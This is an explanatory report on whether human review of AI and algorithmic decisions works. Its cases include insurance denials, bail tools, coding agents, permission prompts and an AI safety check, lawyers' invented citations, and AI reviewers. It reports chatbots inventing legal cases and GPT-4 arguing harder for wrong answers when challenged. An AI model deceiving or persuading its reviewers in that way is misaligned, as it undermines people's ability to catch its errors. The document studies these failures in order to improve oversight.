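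That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, so an insurer can save thousands of hours by having doctors sign off on claims without reviewing them. Cigna disputed the report. It described the software as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, and pointed out that patients had already received the care. Neither point explains how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in just over a second.

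In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to end payment too early and overrode the judgement of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

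The families allege an error rate of about 90%, based on how often denials were reversed on appeal. But they also say that only around 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the reversals do not show how many of the other denials were wrong, though they are a good reason to investigate them.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could examine whether they had done so at UnitedHealth. The ruling did not settle that question, but it suggests that an organisation that promises human review may have to prove in court that the review took place.

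Lawmakers have since addressed what the doctor must do. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's own circumstances. Texas went further in September 2025 by barring the reviewers covered by its law from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

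These laws make it harder to defend denials that doctors sign in batches, but none of the three sets a minimum review time per case. To check whether a doctor exercised independent judgement, a regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long, as well as the name on the denial.

### What discourages reviewers from disagreeing

Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle. Polish job-centre staff mostly accepted the computer's result because they had no time to consider cases in detail. Hearings in the mid-Atlantic bail court usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally decided beforehand from the written report, so they had little chance to learn anything that might justify an override. But time alone is not enough, because the best judges worked under the same conditions as the worst.

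Reviewers may also face worse consequences for overruling the system than for following it. A clerk can blame the computer after accepting a bad recommendation, but not after making a bad override. Polish staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override, and EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Performance targets can also penalise staff for disagreeing with the software. At UnitedHealth's subsidiary, according to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted.

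The same incentive can make officials more lenient. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if the person later offended.

Stricter accountability for reviewers does not necessarily solve this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who had to answer to voters became much more likely, just before their elections, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Public pressure had made the judges more cautious about blame without making their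 decisions noticeably more accurate.

Reviewers can also lack information. The Allegheny workers could compare a score with the caller's account, but a validator in Catalonia has to judge a risk level without a clear view of how the system produced it. Euronews (2024) reports that an audit of RisCanvi called the exact calculations "opaque" and found frontline staff confused about how the system determines risk. Explaining the calculation would help only if staff also knew something about the prisoner that the system had missed.

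Reviewers sometimes have the information and formal power to intervene, but their employer's incentives discourage it. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to check the notices. According to EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices sent, so many employees processed them without proper review. More training would have helped little, because the targets penalised staff for taking the time to find errors.

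## What human review adds when AI drafts documents or acts as an agent

A bail judge can compare a single recommendation, such as to release someone, with her own view of the case, but a clinician checking an AI-drafted visit note may have to review 40 statements. Any of them could be wrong, and the draft's most serious fault may be an omission. To form an independent view, the clinician would have to write the note herself, which is the work the hospital group bought the assistant to save her.

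AI agents are even harder to review because they take a series of actions. A reviewer can approve each action before it happens, often without knowing what the sequence will lead to, or wait for the finished result, when it may be too late to undo some steps. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where many people already use agents and researchers can test whether the finished work is correct.

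### Code that passes its checks and is still wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function per task, and participants could read it, edit it, run their own examples or question the agent before handing it over. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two functions were correct, two had a silent defect that the automatic checks supplied with the task missed, and two had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

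In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The reviews ended in these ways:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
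|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault that was not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more checking than they had to. When they missed the defect, it was usually because their checks could not have revealed it. A manager who recorded only whether participants had tested the code would therefore have counted nearly all of them as diligent. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

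Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Repairing the defect must account for some of the difference, so the figures do not show that slower reviewers catch more defects. The successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures effort by counting keystrokes would not count this time.

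A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure. It is therefore still a hypothesis that alertness fades quickly, and larger studies would need to test it.

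The 39% figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Only seven participants described themselves as advanced programmers, and they fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks took minutes, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes were higher.

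After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped, though practice could explain part of the improvement.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Professional developers have found ways to avoid reading everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 regular users of coding agents, held in July and August 2025. They said they rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put much of their effort in beforehand, setting limits on what the agent could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the job into pieces small enough to test separately.

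Afterwards, they reviewed the result, and several took shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems depended on, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Corrections meant reviewing the code again, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something elsewhere.

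Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary response to having more output than anyone can read. That seems fair, but the experiment with silent defects shows the danger of relying on passing tests. The interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the participants worked for the same company, and most delegated fairly small tasks, which are easier to check afterwards.

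Larger tasks leave more to review at the end. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, usually works for less than a minute before it stops. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

### What people do with permission prompts

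Many agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Claude Code did this by default when Anthropic collected its usage data, between late 2025 and early 2026, but users could turn the prompts off. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary. The data fit that interpretation, but an interruption does not prove that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

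Human involvement was also lower on harder work. In agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic's model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review that took place outside its own systems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. As with the Polish job centres, the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some probably just preferred another approach, though the rejections suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a long series of small ones.

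To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The published totals imply this breakdown:

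| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the AI check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added only six commands to the 937 the AI caught. They might add more if they saw fewer prompts, because they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

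Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The study also does not report how often the AI check blocks harmless commands, which an organisation needs to know to judge the whole arrangement. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

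Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. A hospital group whose agent could order blood tests might apply the same idea by blocking bulk orders and having a person review other orders only if they are unusual.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Court filings are a natural test of whether a personal duty to verify gets people to check. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents and can usually confirm in minutes whether a cited case exists. The judge and the opposing side may also look it up, and courts can impose penalties.

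The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, maintains the main public database of such cases. It listed 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which suggests that lawyers may not have become much more careful. The recent figures could still rise if he finds more decisions from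 those months.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, broke down the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' entries that record a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' entries with a payment | 158 |
| Median payment | $3,000 |
| Largest payment | $110,204 |

The payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Some courts have imposed harsher penalties. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing applicants (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). The court said a "cursory check" of its database would have revealed many of the errors.

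These numbers cannot show how often lawyers fail to verify AI output. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its work, or how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The database also cannot show what would happen without the duty to verify, so it doesn't settle the Houston focus groups' argument about whether clinicians who must answer for mistakes catch more of them.

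Researchers can calculate how common non-existent references are when they have the whole body of documents. Fortune (2026) reports that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Academic authors put their names to what they publish, so the increase suggests that signing one's work is not enough to make everyone check it, although AI may not have produced every non-existent reference.

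People may skip checking partly because it takes time and often nobody notices when it isn't done. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors. Courts do pay attention, but their warnings don't always stop lawyers from repeating the errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that Alabama's supreme court sanctioned a lawyer who repeated the mistake after promising not to.

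Confirming that a case exists is also only the easiest part of checking a citation. Some of the real cases in the Romanian lawyer's submission contradicted her argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which lawyers who had filed invented quotations submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Someone has to read the decisions to catch that kind of error. A rule that lawyers must confirm that every cited case exists could therefore eliminate invented cases but leave false statements of law in place. Similarly, a clinician could confirm that every test in a drafted plan is real without asking whether any are missing.

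The duty does more to establish who must explain the error. In 2026, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because her answers affected the consequences.

The question is harder when several people sign a document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes another Delaware case, in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. All three had a duty to check the brief, but the court considered how much opportunity he had to do so. A clinician who has one minute to review each draft could similarly argue that they had little opportunity to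 check it.

### Asking an AI to check the work

People have too little time to check everything, so many ask an AI to do it. The simplest method is to question the model that wrote the draft, as the lawyers in *Mata* did when they got the decisions from ChatGPT. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also asked the coding agent to check its own code, without telling it what might be wrong.

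The model may also produce arguments for its mistake when a reviewer questions it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo et al., 2025) studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants checked facts or challenged its answers, GPT-4 often responded with more elaborate arguments for its original position. A reviewer who relies on questioning the model can therefore become more convinced of a wrong answer. She needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the court's own database or the patient's list of results.

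A separate AI reviewer avoids some of this, but can make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to judge another AI's recommendations on 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half of the recommendations met every criterion and half broke one. The models always had a customer review that exposed the fault.

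The researchers varied the "trace", a written account of the steps that the first AI had supposedly taken. Each model judged every recommendation without a trace and with three traces of increasing detail. For faulty recommendations, the fullest trace falsely claimed that the first AI had verified the very criterion that the recommendation broke. This did not fool the reviewers. Across 4,551 judgements, they rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. But detailed traces made some of them reject far more correct ones:

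| AI reviewer | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, trace with false or redundant verification claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

These figures come from a version of the test in which the customer reviews did not say which restaurant they described. Adding the restaurants' names reduced Qwen's rate with the fullest trace from 96% to 65%. The remaining mistakes came partly from reviewers treating anything the evidence did not confirm as wrong. Qwen was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so people could not use its confidence scores to filter out the mistakes.

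False rejections send work back to the people the AI reviewer was supposed to relieve. The most detailed traces led to the rejection of 60% of correct recommendations, averaged over the five models. If a first AI gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, a reviewer with that rate would return all 100 faulty outputs along with 540 good ones. Staff who find that about five in six rejections are false alarms may start to approve the rejected outputs without looking at them.

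Chen and colleagues suggest that an organisation keep the trace for investigators but withhold it from the AI reviewer, or give the reviewer a short summary. They also recommend measuring false rejections separately from accuracy. Their result applies to errors visible in the evidence. It does not show whether a convincing trace could lead the reviewer to overlook a fault it has to discover for itself, such as a follow-up test missing from a visit note.

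### Who answers for an AI reviewer

A second AI can catch errors, but it cannot explain itself to a court or bear a penalty. People still choose the reviewing model, decide which cases it reviews and set its threshold for rejection. Unless someone is responsible for those choices, the second AI worsens the problem of many hands by adding another supplier.

Suppose an agent in auto mode deletes a hospital's appointment records. With permission prompts, investigators would probably find that an employee had approved the command, and might blame her. The tester study suggests that her click would be weak evidence that she had thought the command through. Without the prompt, investigators have to ask who gave the agent access to the records, who chose to rely on the AI check, and whether the check's maker had disclosed how often it misses dangerous commands. Those people had more control over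 the risk than the employee did, so this inquiry is likely to be fairer. But it only works if the organisation has recorded their decisions.

The hospital group faces a similar choice if its vendor offers a second model that compares each draft with the patient's test results. The vendor's head of product should be accountable for how well the two models work together, and the group's chief medical information officer for testing them on local visits. Clinicians need to know exactly what the second model checks, or they may stop looking for faults it was not designed to find.

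They should also know where the two models could fail in the same way. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. But agreement is good evidence only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. If both of the vendor's models read the health record once, at the start of the visit, neither will have a result that arrives ten minutes later, and the second model will approve a draft that leaves it out.

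## Designing human review and testing that it works

If the vendor's second model misses the same things as the first, the hospital group still depends on people to catch missing follow-ups. Its clinicians already edit every draft, but nobody knows how many omissions they catch. The group has to decide what reviewers should look at, when, and with what power to intervene, and then measure whether the review works.

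### What the law asks of the system and the reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply with the other high-risk duties from December 2027 at the earliest, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
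- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe stop

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor might build a panel that lists a patient's abnormal results and specify that clinicians open it before signing. The hospital group would then work out how to fit that step into a visit.

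The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch in its duties, because the provider must enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, whose working conditions help to cause it. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a reviewer was biased, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Awareness is also a modest aim, since even doctors trained in AI scored lower in the Pakistani trial when the advice they received contained errors.

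EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the briefing that also describes the hiring and lending experiments, sets more practical conditions. Reviewers need time, authority, information and training, and they must be able to disagree with the system without fearing the consequences. An auditor could check each condition at the hospital group:

| Condition | What to ask |
|---|---|
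| Time | How long does a full check take, and how long does the schedule allow? |
| Authority | Can a clinician reject a draft without anyone's approval? |
| Information | Can she see the test results next to the draft? |
| Training | Has she practised on drafts with real omissions? |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Do managers or targets count rejected drafts against her? |

The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, because direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. The missed follow-ups that the hospital group's safety office found are suitable examples.

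### Which cases a person should see

The group's clinicians review every draft, which spreads their attention evenly over safe and risky ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested alternatives in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), and added estimates for a newer model in August 2026. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

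In the first stage, 1,501 people showed how accuracy varied with the probability on the screen. The researchers used this to predict which designs would work best, and tried them on 2,000 other people:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability every time | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
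| AI when confident; otherwise people, who see its probability | 74.9% |

In the best design, the AI decided whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%. People who saw probabilities in those ranges did worse than if they had followed them, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. This design also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

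People can add less when the model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search got 86.4% of cases right on its own. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that sending people the 13.9% of cases where they should still do better than the model would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while having people decide every case with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

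The participants were amateurs, and the AI's stated confidence was reliable. The hospital's assistant is different because a late test result that the model never read can't lower its confidence. The group would do better to select drafts by known risk. In the vendor's invented test, flagging every visit during which a result arrived would have directed clinicians to 15% of the drafts, which contained more than 60% of the omissions.

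The group should also check a random sample of the other drafts to find errors it did not expect. Sampling is a good way to measure a system, but it does little to protect any one patient. EDPS warns that it often finds an error only after the error has done harm, and that it does not help people whose cases were not in the sample.

### Before or after the output takes effect

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. Searching for bias in hiring decisions is systemic oversight. A third layer enforces regulations and contracts.

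Whether a person must approve an output before it takes effect depends on how soon it could cause harm and whether anyone can undo that harm. Someone should approve an unusual drug order before the pharmacy fills it. A missed follow-up usually causes harm over weeks or months, so the group has time to find it after the visit. Each night, the group's software could list every abnormal result that has neither a follow-up order nor a recorded reason for not ordering one, and a nurse could work through the list the next morning.

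This might protect patients better than asking clinicians to read drafts more carefully. The nurse starts from the test results, so an omission appears as an entry on her list. The list would also catch follow-ups that clinicians forget when they write the plan themselves. But it depends on the results feed, and somebody has to notice when the feed fails.

### Asking for the reviewer's own judgment first

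When there is time, EDPS suggests recording the person's judgment before she sees the AI's, as in the independent first reading in the Swedish mammography study. It describes a similar choice when two people check a decision: the second can see the first one's answer, which lets her reflect on it but may sway her, or both can judge separately, which makes their agreement better evidence.

The benefit depends on how much the person knows that the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best formula for combining each participant's stated probability with the AI's would be 75.3% accurate, barely more than the 74.9% from letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident. Participants had seen the AI's figure before giving their own, so this did not test judging first, but it suggests that collecting human opinions on every case would have added little there. A clinician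 who has just examined a patient probably has more to contribute.

Another approach, "evaluative AI", presents evidence for and against the possible answers without recommending one, so that the user has to weigh the evidence and choose. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people who used it did not seem to think very differently from those with other kinds of AI support. Only 62.6% looked at both sides of the evidence in every round, even though accurate answers earned substantial bonuses.

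Before the drafted plan appears, the group could ask the clinician to tick which of the patient's abnormal results need follow-up. The software would then highlight any that the plan leaves out. She would be judging the one matter on which the assistant is known to fail, without having to write a whole note before seeing the draft, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant.

### What the screen shows and how easily people can disagree

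Explanations, which vendors often offer as an aid to review, can make a wrong answer more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their accuracy fell when they received an incorrect recommendation with a simple explanation. EDPS also cites research that found explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right.

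These findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. "No follow-up needed because the patient is stable" gives the clinician a reason to agree. If the explanation is instead "Based on results received before 10:05", she can look for later results and see that one arrived at 10:20.

The effort it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. All of them had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and half also had to enter the right ones.

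Those who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also made fewer wrong changes, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections.

More than half of the figures used to measure performance were wrong. When a system is usually right, reviewers have far more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one, so making changes slightly harder might improve overall accuracy. Doing so would be a mistake where a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary change. For missed follow-ups, the group should let a clinician flag a doubtful plan with one click and have somebody else work out the details.

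Beck and colleagues also varied whether the most accurate 10% of participants earned a bonus and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Neither made a clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures. A hospital that recruits only enthusiasts to test a new AI assistant may therefore overestimate how well people catch its mistakes.

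### Who can stop the system, and how fast

Reviewing individual outputs is too slow when the system itself is failing. CoSAI gives an example of how an organisation might grade its interventions when an AI agent misbehaves:

| Tier | Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Automated |
| 2 | Active redirection | Agent nears a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
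| 3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| 4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| 5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Security chief or another executive |

Settling the triggers and the authority in advance is sensible, but the table gives the least time to the most senior people, who are usually furthest from the system. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read an alert, and an executive may be asleep. The top two tiers would need either an automatic stop or someone already on duty with permission to act alone.

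It is safer to let junior staff stop the system and require senior approval to restart it. If a clinician pauses the hospital's assistant unnecessarily, her colleagues have to write their own notes for an hour, but patients may not get their follow-ups if she waits for permission while the results feed is down. Stopping an agent that orders blood tests takes more planning, because it may already have sent some orders without recording them. The vendor should specify what happens to unfinished work.

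A person who has the power to stop a system may still fail to use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators faulted both her distraction and Uber's inadequate measures for ensuring that she supervised the car. People find it hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails, so a measurement should trigger the signal to stop wherever possible. For example, if the number of abnormal results without follow-up on the nightly list doubled, the software could alert the head of patient safety, who has the authority to suspend the assistant.

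### What review gains and what it costs

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers check every case, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs. They fix 200 of the 500 errors but add 190 new ones, so 490 errors remain.

With these figures, review fixes errors in 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 of cases and adds errors in 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so it barely meets the earlier condition for raising accuracy. If reviewers wrongly overturned 2.2% of correct outputs instead of 2%, review would add more errors than it fixed. At three minutes a case, the work takes 500 hours, or 50 hours for each net error avoided.

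The organisation could improve on this in at least two ways. It could have a second person spend ten minutes on each of the 390 overrides. Suppose she confirms 90% of the justified overrides and cancels half of the unjustified ones. It could instead review only the 2,000 riskiest cases. Suppose these contain 300 of the 500 errors and the reviewers perform as before.

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left | Staff hours |
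|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Review every case | 200 | 190 | 490 | 500 |
| Review every case and recheck overrides | 180 | 95 | 415 | 565 |
| Review the 2,000 riskiest cases | 120 | 34 | 414 | 100 |

Reviewing a fifth of the cases avoids a net 86 errors, compared with ten from reviewing all of them. That advantage depends on knowing which cases are more likely to contain errors. If the 2,000 reviewed cases were no riskier than average, reviewers would fix 40 errors and add 38, a net reduction of two.

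The totals also count every error equally, so the group should estimate the harm from each kind before it decides what to cut.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

All of these calculations require a catch rate, which ordinary work rarely reveals because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. An organisation can measure it by planting errors. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed them. This keeps screeners alert and records how well they do. Planted errors partly solve the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier raise, because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

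Suppose the hospital group removes a necessary follow-up from each of 100 drafts and clinicians notice 40 of the omissions. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 planted omissions. The uncertainty is greater if a few clinicians review most of the drafts, because the result then depends heavily on them.

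Such a test can't rank individual clinicians, because one who catches four of ten planted omissions could have a true detection rate from under 20% to nearly 70%.

The group also needs the rate of wrongful overrides, which is harder to measure because it is low. If clinicians wrongly change two of 100 correct drafts, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 7%. In the example of 10,000 cases, review stops helping when the rate reaches 2.1%, so the group could not tell from that result whether to keep review. It is more practical to have a senior clinician judge every substantial change that her colleagues make over several weeks of normal work.

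The result depends heavily on which errors the group plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions they had been given. A test made up of obvious mistakes would therefore make the reviewers look much better than they are. The group should copy omissions the assistant has made, including some involving late results.

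Somebody must also check the official answers. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the official answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. Two senior clinicians could agree on each planted omission beforehand, so a reviewer isn't marked down for a reasonable medical judgment.

Planting too many errors can distort the result. If the assistant normally omits one follow-up in 1,000 and the group plants omissions at a rate of one in 20, clinicians may become more alert and catch a larger share than they usually would. Planting errors sparsely over a longer period gives a more realistic figure. Running the programme permanently also avoids the problem, because the extra alertness then continues and helps clinicians catch real omissions.

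No planted error may reach a patient. The software could restore the missing follow-up as soon as the clinician signs, show her what she missed and hold the note until she confirms the correction. The audit trail should label each planted omission so investigators do not mistake it for a real one. Clinicians should know that the programme exists but not which drafts it affects, and managers should not use the results to discipline them. If most clinicians miss the same omission, the cause is probably the screen, the schedule or the assistant.

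The same method can compare two designs. The group could show the list of abnormal results next to a randomly chosen half of the drafts and plant the same omissions in both halves. Detecting an increase in the catch rate from 40% to 50% would take about 385 planted omissions in each half. The group should decide beforehand what catch rate it requires and what it will do if clinicians fall short, or it will be tempted to accept whatever figure it gets.

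### Whether requiring review excuses bad systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and blame the reviewer when that safeguard fails.

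According to EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, and its makers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes. But many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewer. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

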